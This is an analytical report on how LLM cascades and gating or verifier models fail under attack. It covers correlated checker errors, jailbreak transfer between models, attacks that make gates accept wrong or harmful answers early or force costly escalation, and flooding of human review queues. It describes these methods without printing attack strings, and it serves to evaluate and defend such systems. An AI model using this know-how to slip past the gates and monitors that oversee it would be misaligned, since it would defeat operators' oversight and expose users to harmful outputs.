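Adding more checks helps much less if some bad outputs are harder to catch than others, as Han works out in his July 2026 paper. Suppose a check accepts 30% of bad outputs on average. If every bad output has the same 30% chance of being accepted, the share that passes three checks is 0.30³, or 2.7%. But if 30% of bad outputs always pass and the rest never do, 30% get past all three checks, and adding more would not lower that share.

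Real cases probably fall somewhere between these extremes. The share of bad outputs that passes k checks is the mean of aᵏ, which is larger than the mean of a raised to the power k whenever a varies and there is more than one check. With two checks, the difference is simply the variance:

mean of a² = (mean of a)² + variance of a.

Han's example draws a from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. He uses Beta(0.7, 1.63), which has a mean of 0.30 and gives the verdicts of two checks on the same bad output a correlation of 0.3. For three checks, the mean of a³ is

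(0.7/2.33) × (1.7/3.33) × (2.7/4.33) ≈ 0.300 × 0.511 × 0.624 ≈ 0.096.

About 9.6% of bad outputs pass all three checks, over three times the 2.7% that would pass if the checks were independent. The first check accepts 30% of bad outputs, the second accepts 51% of those that passed the first, and the third accepts 62% of those that passed both. The rate rises because each later check sees only bad outputs that have already fooled the earlier ones, not because the checks get worse. Only about 1.5% of all bad outputs have an *a* above 0.9, but they make up about 13% of those that pass all three checks.

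The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what can happen with one upstream model and one gate. If a given attack has the same chance, a, of fooling each model, and a follows the same distribution, then each model fails on 30% of attacks, but the gate accepts 51% of the attacks that have fooled the upstream model (the conditional false-accept rate). Han does not apply his model in this way, and nobody has shown that real attacks follow this distribution.

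Checks also reject some good outputs. Han also draws the chance that a good output passes from a distribution, Beta(8, 4), with a mean of about 0.67. Three checks together then accept 33% of good outputs and 9.6% of bad ones. Passing all three multiplies the odds that an output is good by 0.33/0.096, or about 3.4. If the checks were independent, the multiplier would be (0.67/0.30)³, or about 11.

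The table starts with equal numbers of good and bad outputs and follows them through more checks.

| Number of checks | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs that pass | Good share of accepted outputs | Good share if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 33% | 78% | 92% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 18% | 79% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 5.5% | 75% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 62% | almost 100% |

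After five checks, the quality of the accepted outputs starts to fall. The sixth check accepts about 78% of the remaining bad outputs but only 76% of the remaining good ones, and later checks continue the decline. This happens because good outputs that nearly always pass are even rarer in this example than bad outputs that nearly always pass. A correct but unusual answer may run a small risk of rejection at every check. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would keep adding them and expect near-perfect results.

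Some bad outputs may pass every time, which limits how much repeated checks can help. If a share w of bad outputs always passes, no number of checks can multiply the odds of a good output by more than 1/w. If w is 10% and half the outputs are good at the start, the good share can't exceed 91%, even if the checks never reject a good output. This ceiling is hard to measure. In Han's simulations, with five verdicts per output, bad outputs that always passed looked almost the same as ones that passed 97% of the time, although the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. It took around 50 verdicts to tell them apart.

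This is a model of error, not a measurement of attacks. Han assumes that every check has the same chance of accepting a given output and decides independently of the others. That assumption suits repeated runs of a checker whose answers vary at random, or several closely related checkers. If a decision model always returns the same score for the same input, *a* is either 0 or 1 and running it again changes nothing. Han chose the Beta curves because they give neat formulas.

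For security, the model's biggest limitation is that it draws bad outputs at random, whereas an attacker looks for ones with a high a. An output with an a of 0.95 will get past three checks 86% of the time, however rare such outputs are among ordinary mistakes. So 9.6% could be far too low for a skilled attacker, or too high for an attack that works only because of a quirk in the upstream model.

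### How well attacks transfer

Attacks vary widely in how well they transfer between models. In the best-known demonstration, Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that a jailbreak written for one language model can work on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared text attacks with attacks that directly change a model's internal numbers, and only the text attacks transferred. An attacker who can only send messages is therefore using text attacks, the kind that can transfer to a gate.

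An attack tuned to one model often works much better on models from the same family than on others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took attacks that a program had optimized against Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Attacks tuned to one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B. For attacks tuned to many tasks, the rates were 47.5% and 36.0%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time. Going by these results alone, a gate from another company would seem nearly safe from an attack tuned to the upstream model.

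Other attacks transfer easily between different companies' models. In *Heads of Security* (2026), an automated attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers had hardened with a defence called SecAlign. Without further adjustment, its attacks worked 75% of the time on the larger GPT-OSS-120B and 91% on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results for other targets and settings varied widely.

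The robustness of the original target may explain some of these differences. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) checked whether the tasks on which an injection hijacked one model also led to hijackings of other models. Successes against GPT-5, the most robust model, carried over 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for successes against DeepSeek-R1. Transfer was also uneven in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, but 95 successful attacks on a Qwen model did not transfer to any closed model (one whose weights are not public). Contestants could adapt a successful strategy for other models, which may have made transfer look more common.

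High transfer to a weak model may only mean that most attacks fool that model. Even so, the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matters for gates, because an attack that has fooled a company's strongest model is more likely to fool a small gate that checks the result. An attack on a cheap first-tier model may be too weak to fool a well-made gate.

The best evidence that similarity itself causes transfer comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Then, using three pairs of models,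 they trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. This training made the two more alike internally, and jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the original.

These studies mostly attack models that write text or operate tools. A decision model answers a narrower question, often with different instructions around the hostile text, so it may be easier or harder to fool than those models.

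### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Language models also make many of the same mistakes on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On HELM, a public leaderboard of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

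Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. So buying a more accurate gate from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ from the first model's.

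Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If a wrong option is tempting enough, even models with little in common will choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' choices to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is before it attributes agreement to a particular pair. An attacker who can find or write cases with a tempting wrong answer doesn't need the upstream model and the gate to be related.

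A model is especially poor at catching its own mistakes, which is a reason not to use the same model as both writer and gate. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53 after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 50% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 79% at 8.53.

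Adding judges doesn't necessarily remove the overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models used as judges. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole test. Errors overlap similarly in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

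Even pairwise correlations can understate how often every model in a group is wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as those correlations implied on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right in those cases. On multiple-choice questions the rate was close to zero, even when the subject matter was the same. Lucky guesses may explain part of that difference, so the low rate is not very reassuring for a gate that answers yes or no.

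None of these error studies involved an attacker. They make it plausible that two models will fail together, especially if the models are related, but the same prompt injection could still fool two models that share few mistakes on exam questions.

### When a gate's errors are different enough

A gate that shares some of the upstream model's failures can still stop many others, and it stops more when the two models' failures are less correlated. In Han's model, where each check misses 30% of bad outputs on average, lowering the correlation between checks from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the share of bad outputs that pass all three checks from 9.6% to 3.7%. If the checks failed independently, the share would be 2.7%.

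Real models also benefit from such differences. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. It measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a check. Checkers helped most when the solver came from another model family, and least when they checked their own answers. The more closely a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where a checker that lacks the fact can't do much.

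A stronger checker can also help, but it may escalate some correct answers. When Rajput and colleagues replaced gpt-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-4.1 on harder mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted fell from 42% to about 5%. But the stronger checker escalated 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it escalated roughly one correct answer in seven. A company that wants safety may accept that, but one that built the cascade to save money loses much of the saving.

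Tests of actual attacks are also encouraging. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak methods against several safety filters, and at least one filter could detect nearly every method. Some of the more advanced attacks evaded the filters but became less effective against the model in the process. An attacker who has to fool two different models may therefore have to compromise.

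Counting an attack as caught if at least one filter detects it is generous, because a company has to choose its filter before the attack arrives, or run them all and accept more false blocks. Xin and colleagues also found that attacks that fooled the more robust models were more likely to get past the filters. These are the attacks a gate behind a robust model would face, so the filters' overall detection rates probably overstate how well they would work as such a gate.

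## What happened when whole cascades were attacked?

Cascades lost most of their accuracy when an attack targeted both the small model and the gate, and much less when it targeted only one. The fullest evidence comes from the May 2026 study by Sun and colleagues. On eight of nine accuracy tests with two-stage cascades, the combined attack cut the share of correct answers from 61.5–91.5% to 16–25.5%.

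A gate under attack can fail in two ways. In premature acceptance, the gate accepts a bad answer from the cheap model, so the request never reaches the strong model. In forced escalation, the gate passes on a request that the cheap model could have handled, so the operator pays unnecessarily for a stronger model or a reviewer, though the answers can be as good as before or even better.

### The cascades and the attackers

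Sun and colleagues built 33 cascades from 12 model architectures, following the FrugalGPT pattern. Of these, 23 had two stages and ten had three. The first-stage models included OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The strong models ranged from Microsoft's Phi-3-medium to commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.5. The gate in every cascade was a small language model (BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT or GPT-2) trained to read the request and the answer, then either return the answer or pass the request to the next model.

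The nine datasets cover different kinds of tasks. In four, the model must give a label, for example whether a headline reports that the price of gold is rising or falling. Two contain factual questions, one requires writing a sentence that uses certain words, and one has short arithmetic problems. The last consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each test used 200 items, so each item accounts for half a percentage point.

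The attacker could change only the text of the request. In the white-box tests, the attacker could inspect the small model, the decision module and the rules of the cascade. In the black-box tests, the attacker prepared the text on one cascade and used it unchanged on another.

The white-box tests compared random added text with attacks on the small model only, on the decision module only, and on both. The goal of the attack on both could range from getting wrong answers accepted at the first stage to getting every request escalated. The table gives results for three of the tasks. The gold-headline column comes from a cascade of GPT-2 and Phi-3-medium, and the other two come from a cascade of Qwen2.5 and a larger Phi model.

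| Condition | Gold headlines: correct (escalated) | SQuAD 2.0 questions: correct (escalated) | Harmful requests: blocked (escalated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.0% (55.0%) | 84.0% (42.0%) | 97.0% (67.0%) |
| Random text | 69.5% (69.0%) | 68.5% (77.5%) | 84.5% (77.5%) |
| Attack on small model only | 69.0% (72.0%) | 70.0% (87.0%) | 81.0% (78.5%) |
| Attack on decision module only | 46.5% (45.0%) | 53.5% (60.5%) | 66.0% (53.0%) |
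| Attack on both, for acceptance | 23.0% (21.0%) | 16.0% (26.0%) | 18.0% (22.5%) |
| Attack on both, for escalation | 63.0% (84.5%) | 66.0% (91.0%) | 86.5% (91.5%) |

There were ten two-stage tests because one task appears with two different cascades. When a blocked harmful request is counted as a correct answer, random text lowered performance by an average of 9 percentage points. The attack on the small model lowered it by 11 points, the attack on the decision module by 23, and the attack on both, when it aimed for acceptance, by 57.

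The combined attack did more damage than the two separate attacks added together (34 points). When only the small model fails, the gate can still detect a bad answer and escalate it. When only the gate fails, many of the answers it wrongly accepts are correct anyway. Attacking both models removes both protections.

The attack on the small model lowered performance only slightly more than random text did, though Sun and colleagues describe it as causing strong degradation. It lowered performance more than random text in seven of the ten tests and less in three. So most of its effect on accuracy may come from adding any odd text to the request.

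Random text also made the gate escalate more often in all ten two-stage tests. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that these gates tend to escalate more when the input is merely strange. In a three-stage cascade, however, random text sharply reduced the share of requests that reached the last model on two of three tasks.

### What the largest figures mean

The study's introduction gives four maxima, all relative changes. The next table shows the measurements behind them. The typical values are medians over the two-stage tests, using the goal that caused the most damage of each kind.

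| Reported maximum | Measurement behind it | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy down 84.6% | 81.0% to 12.5% on SQuAD 2.0, three stages | Down 71%, or 55 points |
| Token cost up 148.9% | 102.4 to 254.9 on SQuAD 2.0, two stages | Up 53% |
| Execution time up 108.9% | 2.02 to 4.22 seconds on sentence writing, two stages | Up 38% |
| Jailbreak success up 81.4% | Blocked requests fell from 97% to 18%, two stages | Only one dataset tested this |

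The accuracy maximum is fairly representative, since the typical relative fall is not much smaller. The cost and time maxima are more exceptional. Token cost more than doubled on only two of the ten tests, and time on only one. (Token cost here is a score that weights the tokens by the size of the model that processes them, not a price in dollars.)

The 81.4% figure for jailbreaks is the relative fall in the share of requests the cascade blocked, not the new success rate or the relative increase in successes. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 3% to 82%, a roughly 27-fold increase. In a three-stage cascade, the share rose from 2% to 69%.

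No single attack reached all these maxima, because the attacker has to choose between cheap wrong answers and expensive escalations. On the gold headlines, the attack that aimed for acceptance cut accuracy from 78% to 23% and token cost by 46%, so an operator who monitored only cost would see a saving. An attacker can also do some of both. An attack with an intermediate goal cut accuracy to 43.5% and raised token cost by 19%.

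Forced escalation can raise a cascade's cost only so far, because the most an attacker can do to any one request is send it through every stage. In the ten tests, the attacked cascades cost between 89% and 96% as much as sending every ordinary request to the strong model, which left little of the saving that had justified building them.

### What the gate did with wrong answers

A confusion matrix sorts a gate's verdicts into four groups: correct answers accepted, correct answers escalated, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers escalated. A perfect gate would escalate no correct answers and accept no wrong ones. Sun and colleagues publish their matrices as shaded diagrams, but their other results allow approximate counts for the gold headlines.

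Without an attack, the small model was right on 48% of the headlines, the gate accepted 45% of the answers, and 86.5% of the gate's verdicts were right. Let a be the share of all headlines whose answer was correct and accepted, and b the share whose answer was wrong and accepted. Then

a + b = 45%, and a + (52% − b) = 86.5%.

The second equation adds up the gate's right verdicts, which are the correct answers it accepted and the wrong ones it escalated. The solution is a = 39.75% and b = 5.25%. The same calculation for the attack on both components gives the second column below.

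| Verdicts on 200 headlines | No attack | Attack on both, for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | about 80 | about 13 |
| Correct answers escalated | about 16 | about 19 |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 10 | about 145 |
| Wrong answers escalated | about 94 | about 23 |

The gate accepted about 10% of the small model's wrong answers before the attack and about 86% under attack. It also escalated more than half of the few correct answers. The attack nearly reversed the gate's decisions, so its overall accuracy was 18%, far worse than a coin toss. These figures are approximate, partly because the study's result tables give slightly different accuracies for the attacked cascade, 21% and 23%.

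The 86% is close to the conditional false-accept rate, since it counts only requests the small model had already got wrong. They differ because the small model got 104 of the 200 headlines wrong even without an attack, so the attack didn't cause every error the gate accepted.

An attack on the small model alone can hurt the system even if the gate works as well as before. Suppose such an attack raised the number of wrong answers from 104 to 168, the number seen in the combined attack, while the gate still accepted 10% of them. About 17 wrong answers would then get through instead of 10, and the strong model would have much more work because the gate would correctly escalate the other 151.

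The strong model also reads the altered request, and its accuracy on the headlines fell from 76% to 63% when Sun and colleagues gave it the text from the combined attack. They attribute the damage from the small-model attack to the larger share of wrong answers that reaches the gate. During that attack, the cascade escalated 72% of requests and its token cost rose by half, but its accuracy still fell by 9 points, so the strong model's errors probably contributed too.

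### Why a cascade can be weaker than its strongest model

A cascade loses accuracy when it accepts a weaker model's answer to a request that the strong model would have handled better. Sun and colleagues give an exact formula for this loss by grouping requests by the stage at which they stop.

Suppose a cascade has n stages, and the strong model is the last. Let s₁ be the share of requests that stop at stage 1, e₁ the error rate of that stage's model on those requests, and r₁ the error rate the strong model would have had on the same requests. Define the same quantities for the other stages. Every request stops somewhere, so

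cascade's error = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

strong model's error = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ.

At the last stage the two error rates are equal, because the strong model gives the answer in both cases. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes the last term and leaves the cascade's excess error:

excess error = s₁(e₁ − r₁) + s₂(e₂ − r₂) + … + sₙ₋₁(eₙ₋₁ − rₙ₋₁).

In an invented example, the small model in a two-stage cascade answers 70% of requests. It is wrong on 4% of those requests, and the strong model would have been wrong on 2%. The cascade's overall error rate is therefore 0.70 × (4 − 2) = 1.4 percentage points higher than if the strong model answered everything, which many companies would accept in return for a much lower bill.

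Now suppose an attack raises the share of requests stopped early to 80%. On those requests, the small model's error rate rises to 40%, while the strong model's would be 10%. The excess error becomes 0.80 × (40 − 10) = 24 percentage points. The attack has raised both models' error rates, but the small model's far more, and the gate still lets the small model answer most requests.

If the attack had changed only the share of requests that stop early, the excess would have risen from 1.4 to 1.6 points, whereas changing only the error rates would have raised it to 21 points. A company that monitored only the share of early stops could therefore miss most of the damage in this example.

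The small model contributes s₁e₁, the joint failure rate from the test protocol, which is the share of requests on which the small model is wrong and the gate accepts its answer. Subtracting s₁r₁ removes the cases in which the strong model would also have been wrong. A lower conditional false-accept rate therefore reduces the damage even if the small model remains just as easy to fool.

The excess can also be negative. Without an attack, the gold-headline cascade was right 78% of the time and the strong model alone 76%, an excess of −2 points. Presumably the small model, helped by a gate trained on the task, was right on some headlines that the strong model got wrong. Sun and colleagues conclude that cascades are weaker than their strongest model even on ordinary inputs, but that holds only if the strong model is at least as accurate on the requests that stop early. This is a reasonable assumption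 for most cascades, but it was false for their gold-headline cascade.

Under the combined attack, the same cascade was right 21% of the time, 42 points less often than the strong model alone, which was right 63% of the time on the same altered text. About 79% of requests stopped at the small model. On those requests, the small model's error rate must have been roughly 53 points higher than the strong model's would have been (42/0.79).

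### Attacks made on a different cascade

The attack text also worked on cascades other than the one the attacker prepared it for, though less well. In eight tests that used only open models and changed at least two of a cascade's components, accuracy fell from 82–86% to 37–53%. In all eight, the strong model alone scored 5.5 to 32 points higher than the cascade on the altered text.

How well an attack transferred depended a lot on the gate. When Sun and colleagues kept the language models and replaced only a BERT gate, accuracy fell from between 75% and 79.5% to 28.5% with DistilBERT, 43% with GPT-2 and 52% with ALBERT. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, so its poor result fits the evidence that attacks transfer best between similar models. But ALBERT, which did best, is also a variant of BERT, so how closely two models are related is only a rough guide to how well attacks transfer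 between them.

Tests with commercial language models best indicate what an outside attacker might achieve against a better system. The first two rows below show results for the same cascade under attacks prepared on different cascades.

| Small and strong model | Cascade: before, after | Strong model alone: before, after | Small model alone, after | Excess error: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
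| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5%, 76.0% | 94.5%, 87.0% | 75.0% | 1.0, 11.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5%, 74.0% | 94.5%, 89.0% | 71.0% | 1.0, 15.0 points |
| Grok-3-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0%, 74.5% | 94.0%, 88.0% | 71.0% | 0.0, 13.5 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0%, 75.5% | 92.0%, 89.0% | 72.0% | 1.0, 13.5 points |

Before the attack, these cascades were practically as accurate as their strong models. Afterward, they were only 1 to 3.5 points more accurate than their small models, so the strong models added little accuracy. Costs fell by 15% to 45% across the four tests, which is what premature acceptance of the small models' answers would produce. This differs from Sun and colleagues' statement that such attacks raise costs while reducing accuracy.

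These tests were less black-box than the models' names suggest, because the gates were still small research modules, and in two of the four tests the gate had the same architecture as the one the attacker had used to prepare the text. Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only query the individual models and observe their outputs. The attack remained effective on three datasets, though slightly weaker than with full access.

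It is also unclear whether an extra stage helps or hurts. The largest loss from a transferred attack was in a three-stage cascade, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 13%, and the study takes this as a sign that more stages create more weaknesses. But in two other three-stage cascades, accuracy fell by only about 20 points. When the attacker targeted the second gate, 58% of harmful requests were still blocked, compared with 31% when the attacker targeted the first. A later gate may have less influence because many requests stop before they reach it.

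### Simple defences

The simple defences in the study restored only part of the lost accuracy. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. On the gold headlines, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 23% to 29%. The researchers applied the noise only to the attacker's added text, which a real operator couldn't reliably pick out, so this result overstates how well the defence would work in practice.

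Three filters that remove unusual-looking text did better, raising accuracy to between 41.5% and 50%, still below the cascade's 78% without an attack. Stricter settings damaged ordinary requests. The filter that stopped the most attacks blocked 79% of them at its strictest setting, but it also interfered with 45.5% of harmless inputs. A gentler filter interfered with 6.5% of harmless inputs but stopped only about a quarter of the attacks.

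The attacker hadn't adapted the text to any of these defences, so the results probably overstate how well they work. Another approach is to train the component that assigns requests so that it withstands deliberate changes to them. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) develops training objectives for systems that allocate each input to one of several models or experts. This protection can also have a downside, because a setting in the training trades ordinary allocation quality against robustness.

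### Forcing escalation without spoiling the answer

Some attackers want the strong model's answer. A customer on a cheap plan, for example, may want the expensive model to answer every question at the provider's expense. In *Forced Deferral* (June 2026), Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested such attacks on cascades of multimodal models, which read images as well as text.

Their cascades paired a small and a large model from the same family, either Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The system had no separate decision module. It computed a confidence score from the small model's output and escalated the question to the large model if the score fell below a threshold. The researchers used ordinary inputs to set each threshold so that the system would escalate a chosen share of questions, such as 10%.

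The attacker could inspect the small model's output probabilities but did not know the confidence measure or the threshold. The attack altered only the image, not the question, and kept the image's content readable so that the strong model could still answer. The attacker prepared one alteration in advance and reused it on new images, so each additional attack took almost no extra effort.

On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the attack raised the share of escalated questions close to 100% at most thresholds, even where the system would normally have escalated very few. Blurring the image had almost no effect, and adding text that told the small model to doubt its first choice had a moderate effect.

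The attack made the cascades more accurate. The table shows system accuracy at a threshold that would normally escalate 10% of questions. The confidence score is the small model's probability for its chosen answer.

| Dataset | Gemma 4: ordinary, attacked | Qwen3-VL: ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 74.4%, 89.7% | 80.2%, 88.9% |
| MMMU | 40.2%, 55.1% | 42.0%, 59.7% |
| ScienceQA | 74.8%, 87.3% | 88.4%, 94.9% |

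MMBench had only 117 test questions, so the Gemma cascade's improvement there amounts to 18 more correct answers (105 instead of 87). The other two test sets, with 910 and 2,017 questions, show the same pattern. A provider that checked only accuracy would conclude that its service had improved.

### The choice of confidence measure

The attack lowered all three measures of confidence that Liu and colleagues tried. Answer probability is the probability that the small model gives to its chosen option. Inverse perplexity is an average of the probabilities of all the words in its reply. Jaccard similarity measures how many words the model's answers share when it answers five times.

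| Average confidence on MMMU | Gemma 4: ordinary, attacked | Qwen3-VL: ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.87, 0.04 | 0.73, 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86, 0.49 | 0.80, 0.59 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.48, 0.24 |

Answer probability fell the furthest, but the falls are not directly comparable because the Jaccard score can't fall below 0.20. With five answers, 5 of the 25 comparisons are between an answer and itself, and these always give 1. The attacked Qwen model's score of 0.24 is therefore close to the minimum, and implies that different answers shared only about 5% of their words.

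The choice of measure also made little difference. On MMBench, with a threshold that would normally escalate 10% of questions, the attacked Gemma cascade was 89.7% accurate with answer probability or inverse perplexity and 88.7% accurate with Jaccard similarity. All three measures depend on how concentrated the small model's probabilities are, so an attack that spreads those probabilities out affects all three. Keeping the choice of measure secret would therefore have given little protection.

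An alteration prepared on MMBench also made the cascade escalate nearly all inputs from the other two datasets. The attack still worked when the strong model came from another family, which is unsurprising because the same small model still determined which inputs were escalated. That test doesn't show whether an alteration made for one small model would work on a different one. Compressing the images reduced the effect somewhat but did not restore normal behaviour.

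### How correct answers can exhaust a budget

If a call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the strong model costs 20, a cascade that normally escalates 10% of questions costs an average of 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3 units per question. A question forced to escalate costs 21 units, seven times as much. If every user forced escalation, the provider would pay slightly more than if it used only the strong model, because it would still run the small model first.

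A human review queue is easier to overwhelm because the number of reviewers is fixed. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day, and its gate sends 100 of them to reviewers who can read 150. An attacker then adds 400 requests that the gate also sends to review. Total traffic rises by 4%, but the queue grows to 500, and the reviewers can read less than a third of it.

The decisions may all stay correct as long as everyone waits for a review. But the operator will be under pressure to clear the queue by hurrying the reviewers or accepting more requests automatically. Either response makes it easier for a harmful request to get through, so an attacker could force escalations first to make premature acceptance more likely later. Neither study tested this sequence.

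Routers have a similar problem, although they choose a model before any answer exists. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that can steer a request to a more expensive model, a weaker one, or one with poorer safeguards. It also cites an estimate that automatic routing in GPT-5 saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year.

### How far the results apply to current decision models

The accuracy losses Sun and colleagues measured should not be used as estimates for Jev or OpenAI's Decisions API, because none of their 33 cascades had a general decision model as its gate. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, compared with 1.9 billion for decider-2b. Sun and colleagues also trained their gates on no more than 3,000 examples of a single task. A gate with so little training may rely on superficial features that a few added words can disturb.

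The first-stage models were often weak too. GPT-2 labelled only 48% of the gold headlines correctly before any attack, and few companies would now use it in a product for customers. The small test sets also add uncertainty, but far too little to explain a fall in accuracy from 78% to 23%. With 200 items, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 23% is roughly 17% to 29%.

*Forced Deferral* shows that recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL are not immune. But its gate used the small model's own confidence, whereas a separate decision model can assess the answer without it. The attack may also be unable to reach some decision models directly, since PromptQL's *What Is Jev AI?* states that Jev doesn't accept images as direct inputs. OpenAI's Decisions API does accept them, so image attacks are a more direct concern there.

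The excess-error formula applies to any gate, however large, because it only counts errors. A company that uses a decision model to accept answers from a cheaper model still loses accuracy whenever the gate accepts an answer that the strong model would have improved. A better gate reduces this loss, and testers can use the formula to identify which quantities to measure.

Like the research modules, a decision model in a cascade usually reads the customer's text, and sellers offer these models for the same work. Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1 in October 2026 for uses that include routing, verification and workflow control (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). A verification error can make the cascade accept an answer too early, and a routing or workflow control error can make it escalate needlessly.

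Jev's consistency could help an attacker. An engineer quoted in Thoughtworks' *Jev and the rise of decision models* says that Jev lacks the injected randomness of models that write text. If the same input always gets the same score, a request that gets past the gate once should keep getting past it until someone changes the model, the question or the threshold. Consistency also makes testing easier, because a developer can reproduce a failure and check whether a repair has worked.

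The most useful experiment for a company choosing a gate would replace the BERT module in one of these cascades with a current decision model. The attacker should then be allowed to prepare new text for that gate, because reusing the old attack would test only whether it transfers.

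## How well do current decision models judge hostile text?

Current decision models can recognize many attacks, but most catch few when false alarms must be rare, and an attacker who can practise on a model can often reverse its answers. The evidence dates from the first weeks after these models went on sale. Some of it comes from companies that sell security products or decision models, and the rest from academic papers that other researchers have had little time to check.

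### Forty models and 1,985 emails

Abnormal AI, which sells email security, tested 40 models on the same 1,985 synthetic emails. The company based each email on a difficult case from its real traffic, either an attack or a harmless message that looks like one. The models were Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API, 34 open decision models, and two models that write text (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), each counted twice because it ran at both low and maximum reasoning effort.

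Every model answered three questions about each email: whether it was an attack, which of four kinds it was (attack, spam, bulk mail or safe), and which type of attack it was, if any. To rank the models, Abnormal AI averaged three results into an email score out of 100. Two measure how well a model sorted the emails into kinds and the attacks into types. The third is recall at 95% precision, which is the share of attacks a model flags when 95% of the emails it flags are attacks. A gate's overall false-accept rate is therefore 100% minus its recall.

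The large text-writing models scored highest but were expensive. Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort scored 88.3 and cost $52 per thousand emails. Jev and the Decisions API scored well above similarly priced open models.

At 95% precision, one in 20 of the emails that a company removes from inboxes is legitimate, which is too many for most customers. Abnormal AI therefore also compared the models at 99% precision, where most of them, including every open model as released, caught only a small fraction of the attacks. Kev-4B, one of the open models, caught 7%. The Decisions API caught most of what Luna caught with maximum effort, at a fraction of the cost. Jev was competitive only because of its low price.

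### Why a good score can hide missed attacks

A few harmless emails with very high attack scores can make a detector miss most attacks if it must rarely give false alarms. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless emails, and a model ranks 70 attacks first, then 20 harmless emails, then 880 more attacks, then everything else. A threshold just below those 880 attacks catches 950 attacks with 20 false alarms, for 95% recall and almost 98% precision. To reach 99% precision, the threshold has to exclude the 20 harmless emails, which also excludes the 880 attacks ranked below them and reduces recall to 7%.

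This weakness would barely affect the email score, which only measures recall at 95% precision. Other summary measures canob­scure it too. With low reasoning effort, the text-writing version of Luna matched the Decisions API on average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, but fell far behind at 99% precision.

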